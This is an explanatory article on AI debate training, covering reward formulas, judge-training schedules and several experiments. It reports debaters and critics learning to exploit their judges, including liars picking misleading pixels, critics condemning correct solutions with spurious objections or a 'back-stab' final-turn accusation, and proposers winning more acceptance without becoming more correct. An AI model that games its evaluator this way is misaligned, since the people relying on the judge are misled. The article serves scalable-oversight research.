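# Training the judge in AI debate: the order of updates and the ways judges fail

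## How debate training works and which parts can be updated

AI debate is a method for training language models in which two models argue over a question, a judge gives a verdict, and the verdict becomes the reward that trains the models. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it at OpenAI, in *AI safety via debate*, as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to check directly, a problem called scalable oversight. They had a human judge in mind. In most training experiments since then, the judge has been another language model, usually weaker than the debaters, and it can be trained too. Whoever sets up the training therefore has to decide whether to train the judge and, if so, whether to do it before training the debaters, in turns with them, or in the same steps.

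### One debate and its rewards

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate about why a family in a short story is travelling through space together. Answer A is that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and answer B is that they hope to make money. One copy of a model is prompted to defend A and a second copy to defend B. Each writes an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech in reply. Debater A quotes a character's plan to build up a community. Debater B quotes the grandfather on his hundred million dollars, and A replies that the grandfather is airing a personal grievance. The judge reads all four speeches and estimates the probability that each answer is correct.

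Write $p$ for the judge's credence in answer A, meaning the probability the judge gives it. Each debater's reward is the judge's credence in the answer that debater had to defend:

$$r_A = p, \qquad r_B = 1 - p, \qquad r_A + r_B = 1$$

If the judge assigns 0.75 to debater A, A receives a reward of 0.75 and debater B receives 0.25. Training then makes speeches like those that received higher rewards more likely. Researchers often describe the game in zero-sum form, which subtracts one half from each reward to give +0.25 and −0.25 without changing either debater's best strategy. A judge that only names a winner can produce the same rewards if it is sampled repeatedly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sampled their judge eight times per debate and rewarded each debater with its share of the votes, so a six-to-two split also gives 0.75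 and 0.25.

Arnesen and colleagues also tried rewarding debaters with the logarithm of the judge's confidence and with its log-odds. Debaters trained on either one won a little over 40% of their debates against debaters trained on the plain credence. With a logarithm, the two debaters' scores also no longer add up to a constant. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ranked human debaters by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's credence. If the judge gives one side a credence of 0.75, the two debaters score about −0.42 and −2, while an undecided judge gives each of them −1, so their total is higher when the judge learns nothing.

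Because the rewards have a constant sum, one debater's loss is the other's gain, so each benefits from exposing flaws in the other's case. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but decided against it because nobody has a definition of honesty to put in the reward, and two debaters with a shared interest could agree on a consistent lie. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) formalizes the approach, again with payoffs that sum to one. It shows that where a suitable debate procedure exists, the debater on the correct side has a strategy that secures a higher expected payoff whatever the opponent does. The result assumes that the judge carries out a fixed checking procedure correctly, which is hard for a language model reading free text.

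### A training method, often taken for a way of answering

The 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues sorts tasks by how hard they are for people to supervise. People can show a system how to do some tasks. For others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, they can only recognise a good result when they see one. The hardest tasks have answers whose flaws are too subtle for a person to spot. For these, the proposal has a second model point out the flaw and the first model respond, and the exchange continues until the dispute is narrow enough for a person to settle. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes two weeks. The judge does not have to compare every destination,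 because each debater has a reason to raise the strongest objection to the other's choice.

"AI safety via debate" supports this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. In the analogy, the judge is a simple, fast algorithm. If it can only check single answers, it can supervise NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. If it judges debates between perfect players, it can supervise PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. The paper is explicit that this is an analogy. With real judges, the method depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper leaves to experiment.

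Both debaters see the question and state an answer, then take turns arguing. After training, the system can state its answer without the debate. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, called debate "a way to get a training signal for complex goals". Brown-Cohen and Kenton take the same view in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the 2026 experiment of the same name. They keep only the first model's opening answer, and they would accept an opponent that lies during training as long as the answers are correct.

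Readers often miss that debate can be a training method, partly because the name is also used for something else. In "multi-agent debate", the subject of *Prepare Reasoning Language Models for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), several models propose solutions to a question and revise them in response to one another, which improves answers at the time of use. The other reason is that much of the best-known work on debate before a judge did not update the debaters' weights. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) imitated training by sampling up to 16 arguments and keeping the most persuasive. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran about five million model calls across nine tasks and reported that they had no direct evidence about debate as a training method. Such tests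 measure how well a judge handles current debaters, but they provide much less evidence about how it would handle debaters that had learned to exploit its weaknesses over thousands of updates.

### Assigned and chosen positions

In the story about the travelling family, a prompt handed each debater its answer. This is an assigned position. Michael and colleagues assigned positions so that every debate would have exactly one correct side, which let them measure whether judges could find it. The price is that on every question one debater has to argue for something false. The 2018 proposal lets debaters choose, and both may defend the same answer. (For their own small test, Irving and colleagues nonetheless fixed one honest player and one liar.)

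When a debater chooses its position, the usual design has a proposer that writes a solution, a critic that attacks it, and a judge that decides whether it is right. If the proposer earns $r$, the critic earns $1 - r$. This reward gives the critic an incentive to attack even correct solutions, so its side is fixed even though it isn't assigned an answer to defend. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a looser version in which the critic may agree with the proposer. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tried a halfway form, "open debate", in which one debater defends the answer the model would have given unprompted and its opponent defends the other answer.

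The design determines what the reward can change. With assigned positions, training changes how a model argues and affects the model's own answers only as a side effect. With a proposer, the reward acts on the answer directly. A debater with an assigned position may also abandon it by refusing, conceding, arguing the other side, or arguing so weakly that it reveals which answer it thinks is wrong, whereas a proposer with doubts can propose a different answer.

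### Consultancy, self-play and the hidden passage

Michael and colleagues introduced a comparison called consultancy to test whether the opponent in a debate contributes anything. A single model or person, the consultant, argues to the judge for one of the two answers, chosen by coin flip. They meant it as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, where a system learns to sound right to someone who cannot tell whether it is right. With human experts in the speaking roles, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. With GPT-4 in those roles, they were right in 78% and 80%, no detectable difference. Khan and colleagues later found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy when models served as both experts and judges. They also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

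Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat, because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. So they also tested a version in which the consultant chooses its answer. The judge believed the consultant about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong, which makes the judge's verdict a poor basis for a reward. Arnesen and colleagues added "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither speaker has seen the other's. Comparing double consultancy with debate isolates the effect of rebuttal.

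Debate training usually uses self-play, in which both debaters are copies of one model with different prompts. Irving and colleagues wanted the two sides evenly matched because a much stronger debater could tell lies its opponent couldn't refute. Self-play also provides an opponent that improves at the same pace. They also worried that both debaters might learn to be honest and lose the skill of catching lies through lack of practice, after which one could win by lying again. When the two positions are assigned, the average reward in self-play is one half however good the model gets, so it doesn't show progress. Researchers therefore measure skill by matching a model against other versions of itself. Arnesen and colleagues had the models debate every question twice, swapping sides, because some answers are easier to defend.

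Many of these experiments use the same reading task, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Skimming the passage is often not enough to answer them. For debate, researchers keep two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters read the whole passage, while the judge sees only their arguments and the quotations they select, which software can check against the text. Hiding the passage makes the judge the weaker party without requiring a superhuman debater. This worked as intended for Michael and colleagues. In 91% of their debates, the judge's initial probability for each answer was within five percentage points of 50%, and an average human debate revealed 3.5% of the passage.

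One weakness of the task is that the stories are in the public domain, so a language model judge may have seen them in training. A more serious weakness is that the debaters know more than the judge but don't necessarily reason better. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, and found that it gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over answering alone.

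### Who learns, and when

Training can update three parts of the system: the judge, the debater, and the debater's opponent. In self-play, the debater and its opponent share weights, so they change together. A separate opponent can be frozen (not updated) during a training phase, but this requires holding a second model in memory. The schedules below concern the judge.

| Schedule | Judge | Debaters |
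|---|---|---|
| Judge fixed throughout | Frozen from the first step to the last | Update against the same judge all along |
| Judge trained on frozen debaters | Updates on their debates | Frozen while the judge learns; may train afterwards against the finished judge |
| Alternating | Updates for a phase, then freezes | Update while the judge is frozen, then freeze in turn |
| Simultaneous | Updates in the same training steps as the debaters | Update in the same training steps as the judge |

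An experiment can move from one row to another. Arnesen and colleagues first fine-tuned a judge on human verdicts about existing transcripts, then froze it and trained their debaters. Researchers also use the terms for these setups loosely. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) described a judge and debaters learning "simultaneously, kind of in alternating iterations". The Anthropic progress update on the same experiments lists both a judge trained with "a fixed population of debaters" and debaters trained simultaneously with the judge.

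Updating the judge requires training data, usually questions whose answers the experimenters already know. Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed in their image test because joint training would have relied on knowing the truth, and debate is meant for cases where nobody does. The judge can instead learn from human verdicts. The 2018 proposal included training a model to predict them, since people cannot judge every debate. Michael and colleagues proposed continuing to collect verdicts as the debaters improve, so that the judge does not fall behind.

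### Exploitation in both directions

Judge hacking is when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors, without a better argument or answer. Training rewards debaters for finding these weaknesses. Khan and colleagues found some before any training. Their judges favoured longer arguments and were swayed by the order in which the debaters appeared, so they capped the word count and ran each verdict twice with the order reversed. Training debaters against a judge that favours longer arguments will produce long speeches.

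A judge can also reach the right verdict because a debater argues badly. In experiments by Michael and colleagues, human judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, and 74% when it argued for the right one. The researchers suggest that judges could tell when the consultant was lying because it lied badly. A judge trained on known answers can come to rely on shortcuts like this, which predict the right verdict in the training data but have no bearing on why an answer is correct. These shortcuts stop working once the debaters learn to argue a false position well. A frozen judge cannot learn new shortcuts, though it may already have some from earlier training. However, its errors also stay the same, which gives the debaters a chance to find them.

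### Two kinds of accuracy

Judge accuracy is how often the verdict matches the known correct answer. Arnesen and colleagues count a verdict as correct when the judge gives the right answer more than half the probability. Judge accuracy is the natural measure when debaters are assigned positions, because they don't choose their answers. When a proposer chooses the answer, a second measure is the share of its answers that are right. Arcadia Alignment, a group studying debate training, treats this share as the final test because only the answer is used after training.

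If a proposer solves 90 out of 100 problems and the judge accepts every answer, the judge is 90% accurate, but the proposer learns nothing because every answer gets the same reward. Kenton and colleagues (2026) therefore tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth, and plotted the proposer's accuracy separately. They also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the proposer's answers improved while the critic was learning to win with spurious objections.

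## Training debaters against a judge that never changes

The simplest schedule freezes the judge before debate training starts and keeps it frozen throughout. There are three reasons to do this. A frozen judge always scores the same transcript the same way, so the debaters' objective doesn't change. Their reward is the judge's credence, so training them doesn't require knowing the correct answers. And if judge accuracy rises during training, the improvement must come from the debaters, because the judge hasn't changed.

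Freezing the judge removes only one of two sources of change in the reward. In self-play, the credence that a speech earns also depends on what the opponent wrote, and the opponent changes with every update. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory under which self-play should settle on optimal play. They noted that a pool of opponents from different stages of training sometimes keeps self-play from cycling. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used such a pool, but later versions worked without one.

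### A judge that sees six pixels

In 2018 Irving and colleagues tested a fixed judge on images instead of text. They used MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a convolutional network, a common kind of image classifier, that had to identify each digit from a few pixels. They trained one judge on six pixels per image and another on four, drawn at random from the nonzero pixels, which make up the pen strokes. The six-pixel judge was right 59.4% of the time and the four-pixel judge 48.2%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

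Two players then debate before a frozen judge. Both see the whole image, and one claims the true digit while the other claims a false one. They take turns revealing one nonzero pixel each until the judge has six pixels or four, depending on the judge. The player whose digit gets the higher score from the judge wins. Players can't misreport a pixel, but the one claiming the false digit can choose pixels that mislead the judge.

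The players were tree search programs rather than trained models. To choose each pixel, they tried 10,000 possible continuations, scored them with the judge itself, and favoured the moves that led to wins. This approximates debaters that have learned everything about how their judge responds, so it is a harsh test of a frozen judge.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar names its digit first | Debate, liar keeps its options open |
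|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| Four | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

When the liar had to name its digit first, the researchers played nine games per image, one for each possible lie, and the honest player had to win all nine. That makes the result roughly comparable to picking the right digit out of ten. When the liar did not have to name a digit, it won if the judge ended on any wrong digit, which helped it a great deal. In four-pixel games of this kind where the honest player moved first, the honest player won only 51.0% of the time, barely better than the judge did on random pixels.

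The judge had been trained on random pixels, but in the debates it saw pixels that the players had picked to win. A liar who wants a 4 to pass for a 9 can reveal only the parts of the 4 that a 9 would share, and the judge scores them as if they were a fair, random sample of the digit. The mismatch also helps the honest player, who can pick the most telling pixels, and on balance the honest player gained more from it.

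The mismatch changed which errors the judge made. On random pixels the errors were fairly scattered, but in debates the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, and a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues think the likely cause is the rule that players may reveal only nonzero pixels. Without that rule, an honest player could disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. If they are right, changing the rules of the debate might have fixed many of the remaining errors without any change to the judge.

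A judge trained on the debates might have learned to distrust claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, but it would have needed the true digits during debate training. The frozen judge also needed the true digits, but only before debate training began.

### What training without labels leaves open

In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (2019), Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a question-answering model on reading exams and then used it as a fixed judge. They trained other models, called evidence agents, to pick the sentences from a passage that would most raise the judge's probability for an assigned answer. Training the agents required the judge's probabilities but not the right answers. The researchers noted that even a judge trained on a few labelled examples could supply targets for any number of unlabelled questions.

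The researchers then showed people the chosen sentences, using four-option questions from English exams for Chinese students. After reading one sentence, people chose the answer it was selected to support 42.0% of the time if the best agent had selected it and 41.6% if a human annotator had. With no sentence, the figure was 25%. So evidence selected to convince a fixed model also convinced people, even of wrong answers. Reading a sentence from the agent raised how often people chose a given wrong answer from 15.8% to 31.1%, and how often they chose the right answer from 52.5% to 74.6%.

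Without labels, a debater gets the same reward for persuading the judge of a false answer as of a true one. Judge accuracy can therefore rise only if training helps the debater with the correct answer more than it helps the opponent. This explains why Khan and colleagues found opposite trends in judge accuracy for debate and consultancy. Stronger debaters gained a larger advantage from defending the correct answer, whereas selecting consultants for persuasiveness helped them persuade the judge most when they were wrong.

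The choice of questions also relies on labels. In the reading experiments, one of the two answers is always correct because someone who knew the correct answer included it. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who had worked on several of these experiments, said that researchers had done little to work out how a judge should pick between two wrong answers so that the model still improves. Labels are also needed to decide when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues point out that without them, nobody can tell when a model has begun to exploit its judge or which checkpoint (saved version of the model) is best. The premise therefore holds for computing the reward, but not for setting up the experiment or checking that it worked.

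### Calibrating the judge before freezing it

Arnesen and colleagues applied these ideas to language models in 2024. An earlier attempt at Anthropic to train debaters had not significantly raised judge accuracy. Arnesen's team wanted to use OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo as the judge because Khan and colleagues had found it accurate, but the off-the-shelf model had two faults.

One problem was that the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was overconfident. A judge is calibrated if about 70% of the verdicts it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and overconfident if fewer are. GPT-4-Turbo's probabilities clustered near 0% and 100%. Since a debater's reward is the judge's credence, a judge that is nearly certain of every verdict gives almost the same reward to a decent speech and an excellent one.

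The judge's other fault was that it tended to agree with whoever was speaking. In consultancy, where a single speaker defends the wrong answer half the time, GPT-4-Turbo sided with the consultant 72% of the time before the consultant had any training. This bias does less harm in debate, where the judge hears both sides, but it would have made consultancy an easy baseline for debate to beat. Michael's talk raises this problem about the experiment by Khan and colleagues, in which the judge sided with consultants about 90% of the time.

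Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned the judge first. They used 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from the two earlier studies, in which the speakers were people or GPT-4-Turbo. The labels were the human judges' verdicts and confidence levels, and roughly one verdict in ten may have been wrong. This trained the judge to predict what a human would decide, much as the 2018 proposal had suggested.

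The researchers trained the judge to write its confidence as a number, but the best-calibrated measure was the probability the model gave to each debater's name when it announced the winner. On held-out transcripts, the fine-tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated than the original for both debate and consultancy. The researchers then froze the fine-tuned judge and used it for both.

### Turning verdicts into training data

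The debaters started from Llama-3-8B, a much smaller open model from Meta, in a version that can read a whole story at once. The researchers first trained it to imitate 2,574 speeches by people and GPT-4-Turbo, mixed with general instruction-following examples so that it could still follow prompts. This supervised model was the starting point for everything that followed.

For the debate training itself they modified direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt. Ordinary DPO records only which response is better. The judge's credence also shows by how much, and the modified version keeps that information. Take two speeches, $y_0$ and $y_1$, that defend the same answer at the same point in a debate. The judge's scores set a target for how strongly the model should prefer the first:

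$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\big(\gamma\, r(y_0) - \gamma\, r(y_1)\big)$$

Here $r$ is a speech's reward, the credence the judge is expected to give the speaker's side after that speech. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $\gamma$, which was 7 for debate, sets how much a difference in reward counts. If the two speeches earn 0.8 and 0.6, the target is $\sigma(1.4)$, or about 0.80. If they earn 0.62 and 0.60, the target is about 0.53, so the model learns very little from the pair. Ordinary DPO would treat the higher-reward speech as the outright winner in both cases.

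The model's own preference depends on how much more likely each speech has become since training began. Call this change $g$, measured on a logarithmic scale:

$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training writes speech $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model. The preference is then

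$$P_\theta = \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_0) - g(y_1)]\big)$$ The coefficient $\beta$, set to 0.5, controls how far the model has to move. To reach the target of 0.80, it must make the better speech about 16 times likelier relative to the worse one than it was under the reference model. With $\beta$ at 1, a factor of about four would do.

The loss, which training minimises, compares the two preferences:

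$$\mathcal{L} = H(P, P_\theta) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x)$$

$H$ is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model's preference equals the target. The second term makes the higher-scoring speech, $y_w$, more likely in absolute terms, because DPO alone could widen the gap by making both speeches less likely. Its weight $\alpha$ was only 0.005. (The paper prints this term as $+\alpha\pi_\theta(y_w)$, which would make the better speech less likely if minimised. The negative logarithm matches its description of the term as a supervised loss.)

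Debaters won more often when their training took into account how strongly the judge preferred one side. After one iteration, debaters rewarded with the log-odds of the judge's credence won 71% of debates against debaters trained with ordinary DPO, and those rewarded with the logarithm of the credence won 67%. The researchers kept the plain credence, which had beaten both. This is a practical reason to calibrate a judge before freezing it, since differences in its credence are useful only if they reflect how likely an answer is to be correct.

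To get pairs of speeches with scores, the researchers used branching rollouts:

1. They pick one debater at random as the target. It writes two alternative opening speeches, and its opponent writes one.
2. This gives two versions of the first round. In each, the target writes two alternative second speeches and the opponent again writes one.
3. The judge scores the four finished debates. A second speech gets the credence from its own debate, and an opening speech gets the average over the two debates that contain it.

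Suppose the first opening leads to credences of 0.8 and 0.6, and the second to 0.5 and 0.3. The openings' average scores are 0.7 and 0.4, which give a target preference of about 0.89 for the first. Each branch also supplies a pair of second speeches, so one question yields three pairs for each side. The 1,252 training questions yielded 7,512 pairs in total. Averaging two debates gives only a rough estimate of how good an opening is, but no step uses the correct answer.

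Training ran for two iterations. In the first, the researchers trained the supervised model on 7,512 pairs from its debates against itself. In the second, the resulting model debated itself to produce another 7,512 pairs. The researchers pooled and shuffled both sets, then went back to the supervised model and trained it on all 15,024. Every result they report comes from checkpoints of this final run.

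The researchers could pool debates from different iterations without rescoring them because the judge, and therefore the reward, had not changed. If the judge had been learning too, half of the data would have had out-of-date scores, and the researchers would have had to rescore those debates or discard them. The older pairs were still out of date in one respect, since the opponent in them was the weaker supervised model.

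### What the debaters and the judge gained

Arnesen and colleagues tested the checkpoints on 433 questions from stories that the debaters had not seen in training. In a tournament among checkpoints, the supervised model won 31% of its debates and the fully trained model won 67%. Head to head, the fully trained model beat the supervised one 82.5% of the time. Over the same training, judge accuracy in self-play debates rose by a statistically significant 4 percentage points ($p < 10^{-6}$). Accuracy also rose on the harder questions, where the supervised model would have picked the wrong answer.

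The consultants became more persuasive too. The judge sided with the supervised consultant 36% of the time and with the fully trained one about half the time (the paper gives both 50% and 52%). But judge accuracy showed no trend that the researchers could distinguish from noise.

Training also changed how the speakers quoted the story. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from it than the supervised model did, while trained consultants quoted 70% fewer, although this figure varied so much that the drop was barely significant. In a trained consultant's second speech, 98% of the quotations repeated ones from the first. Extra quotations give more evidence to a judge that cannot read the story, which is the most likely source of the gain.

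Rebuttal seems to have contributed little. Averaged over all checkpoints, judges were right in 77% of debates and 75% of double consultancies, which have no rebuttal. They did just as well with one-round debates, which allow no reply, as with two-round ones. Debate worked in this experiment mainly because the judge could compare two well-evidenced cases, whereas Irving and colleagues had expected it to work because debaters would expose each other's errors.

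The one-round version also gives the best evidence that the training itself mattered. With a single round, the judge reads two opening speeches side by side in both debate and double consultancy, so the two differ only in how the speakers were trained. Early in training, the judge was equally accurate with both. In the second half, it was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with every consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was significant for all consultancy checkpoints except the last.

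### How much of the gain belongs to the debaters

The judge never trained on transcripts from these debaters, so it could not have learned during the run how a Llama debater sounds when defending a falsehood. The 4 points therefore cannot come from that kind of shortcut, which is much harder to rule out when the judge trains alongside the debaters. The debaters earned their reward by winning, not by making the judge accurate.

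The judge could still have learned shortcuts before it was frozen. It was trained on human and GPT-4-Turbo transcripts from the same collections that the debaters first learned to imitate. If speakers in those transcripts showed telltale signs when defending a wrong answer, the judge may have learned to use those signs, and freezing it would have preserved the shortcut.

The judge may also have been unused to the way these models argue. The 36% figure for the supervised consultant is suspiciously low, because a calibrated judge should side with a consultant about half the time. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the judge, used to stronger speakers, was sceptical of the Llama model, either because it argued less well or because its speeches looked different. The instructions may have added to this scepticism, because they told the judge to rule against a consultant if a speaker with the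 correct answer would have had stronger arguments. A weak speaker would therefore seem to be defending the wrong answer.

The same could have happened in debate. Training may have made the debaters' speeches more like those the judge already knew, and the judge may have become more accurate for that reason. The consultancy results count against this explanation, because the judge also became less sceptical there as training went on but did not become more accurate. Familiarity alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement in debate, though the experiment can't rule out that it contributed.

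### Asking a second judge

Debaters trained against one frozen judge may pick up habits that work only on that judge. To check for this, Arnesen and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4o, judge the same checkpoints. GPT-4o had not been trained as a judge and had played no part in the rewards. The correlation between the two judges' win rates across checkpoints was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. What the debaters had learned worked on both judges, but much of what the consultants had learned worked mainly on the judge they had trained against.

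Perez and colleagues had run into the same problem in 2019. Some of their agents chose sentences by trying every one on the judge, while others learned to predict how the judge would react. On the exam questions, people found the predicting agents' choices more convincing, even though the searching agents had more information about the judge. The researchers suspected that the search sometimes chose a sentence that swayed the judge for no good reason, and that the predicting agents couldn't exploit such quirks because they were too hard to predict.

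The test needs few resources and no labels, but a high correlation shows only that the two judges rank the checkpoints alike, and both could be wrong. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o come from the same company and may share weaknesses, such as a bias toward long quotations, relevant or not. The second judge may also partly explain the low correlation for consultancy. If GPT-4o agreed with consultants as readily as GPT-4-Turbo had before its fine-tuning, every consultant would have won most of the time, leaving little variation in win rates to correlate. A stronger test would use human judges or models from several developers, and would compare accuracy as well as win rates.

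The experiment also put only moderate pressure on its judge. The debaters knew the story and the judge did not, but the judge was far more capable overall than the 8-billion-parameter debaters. They had two rounds of data collection in which to discover the judge's weaknesses, and the final run could learn only from debates already collected. The questions all came from a single reading task. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that, on coding and logic problems where the judge can see everything, debate helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train debaters continuously against a weaker, frozen judge, and concluded that judge hacking is probably the default outcome unless something restricts the debaters.

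## How debaters learn to exploit a fixed judge

Two experiments, reported by Wells and colleagues in July 2026 and Kenton and colleagues in August, put frozen judges under much more pressure than Arnesen and colleagues had. Both used reinforcement learning, which generates new debates from the current model at every step, so a trick that wins one debate soon turns up in many. In both, a proposer solved mathematics problems, a critic attacked the solutions, and a judge decided whether the final answer was right. The researchers knew the correct answers but didn't use them to reward the debaters, so they could measure how far the verdicts drifted from the truth.

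### When reward and truth come apart

A rising reward can mean that the answers are better, or that the debaters have learned what the judge mistakes for a good answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two by writing the judge's score as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the reward a perfect judge would give, $B$ is the amount added by the judge's biases, such as a bonus for length, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Judge hacking occurs when training raises the average of $B$ while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls. Nobody can observe $r_{\text{true}}$ on most tasks that need an AI judge, so researchers study hacking on problems with known answers.

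*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a Gemma model from Google that was trained on grade-school mathematics, with its own verdicts on its answers as the reward. In one run, a single iteration raised the share of answers it accepted from 65.2% to 81.3%, while the share that were correct went from 24.2% to 23.4%. The acceptance rate rose sharply in three of the five runs. A Qwen model from another developer, which had supplied none of the rewards, also accepted more of the wrong answers after training (61.7%, up from 34.5%). Using a second judge, as Arnesen and colleagues did, would therefore have made the answers appear to be improving. Hacking almost disappeared when the reward came from a model that solved each problem before seeing the answer. But accuracy still didn't reliably improve, and this remedy requires a judge that can already solve the problems.

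The same pattern appears with frozen judges and no critic. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen models on grade-school problems in twelve pairings with eight judges. The judges accepted more answers over time in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded acceptance rates, but average accuracy on unseen problems rose by no more than four percentage points in any pairing. In the worst case, the judge went from accepting 62% of answers to all of them, while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. The wrong answers often looked careful. In one, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted the answer.

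Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) because they needed a measure that also reflects hacking by the critic, which makes the judge reject too many solutions. MCC is calculated from four counts: correct solutions that the judge accepts ($TP$) or rejects ($FN$), and wrong solutions that it accepts ($FP$) or rejects ($TN$).

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FN \times FP}{\sqrt{(TP+FN)(FP+TN)(TP+FP)(FN+TN)}}$$

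Suppose a proposer writes 100 solutions and 70 are correct. These invented numbers show a judge before any hacking, after a proposer has learned to exploit it, and after a critic has:

| | Before hacking | Hacked by the proposer | Hacked by the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted ($TP$) | 63 | 68 | 21 |
| Correct, rejected ($FN$) | 7 | 2 | 49 |
| Wrong, accepted ($FP$) | 9 | 24 | 3 |
| Wrong, rejected ($TN$) | 21 | 6 | 27 |
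| Share accepted (proposer's reward) | 72% | 92% | 24% |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 48% |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

In the first column, the numerator is 63 × 21 − 7 × 9 = 1,260 and the denominator is about 2,058, which gives an MCC of 0.61. When the proposer hacks the judge, the proposer's reward rises by 20 points even though it produces no more correct solutions than before. The MCC falls by half, but judge accuracy falls only from 84% to 74%, because most solutions are correct and the judge now accepts nearly everything. When the critic hacks the judge, the critic's reward rises from 28% to 76%.

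Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking in their experiment as an MCC that falls over training. That definition is slightly too broad, because MCC also depends on how many solutions are correct. If the proposer in the first column improved until 90 of its 100 solutions were right, and the judge still accepted 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, the MCC would drop to 0.49. A better proposer's remaining errors may also be subtler and harder to catch. A falling MCC is strong evidence of hacking only when the proposer's accuracy is flat or falling too, or when the transcripts show how one side is fooling the judge.

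### Critics that condemn correct solutions

Wells and colleagues used competition problems from the two hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH, a public dataset. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The researchers ran the experiment with two frozen judges, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and another copy of the Qwen model.

In the two-turn protocol, the proposer gives a solution and the critic attacks it. The four-turn protocol adds a reply from the proposer and a final response from the critic. The team compared both with consultancy, which here means a proposer faces the judge without a critic, and with training that rewards the proposer for matching the known answer. They expected accuracy to be lowest with consultancy and highest with training on the known answers.

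With the weaker judge, the proposers trained in debate did end up between the two. With the Qwen judge, all the runs looked similar because that judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly. The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. These curves come from one random seed, and the team put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts, so this is weak evidence that debate beats consultancy.

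In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, judge accuracy dropped steeply after the first 50 steps, even as the answers improved. Most of the drop came from the judge rejecting correct solutions. The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to attack every proposal in harsh, emotive language, calling it incomplete or below the standard of a proof whether or not it contained an error. Wells and colleagues call this the spurious-critique strategy.

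The critic also learned to say in its first turn that the proposal appeared correct, then declare it incorrect in its second and final turn, a tactic the researchers call a "back-stab". The proposer has nothing to rebut at first, and no turn left to respond once the critic makes its accusation. The Llama judge appeared unable to resist this tactic. The Qwen judge also came to reject more correct solutions, but the change was slower and smaller.

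### Why the proposer kept improving

A proposer can learn to solve problems even from a judge that rejects correct solutions, because the update depends on relative rewards. Wells and colleagues ran eight debates on each question and compared the proposer's reward in each with the average over the eight. Training reinforces solutions that did better than this average and discourages those that did worse.

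Let $c$ be the probability that the judge accepts a correct solution and $w$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If a fraction $f$ of the eight solutions is correct, the average reward is $fc + (1-f)w$, and a correct solution can expect to beat it by

$$(1-f)(c-w)$$

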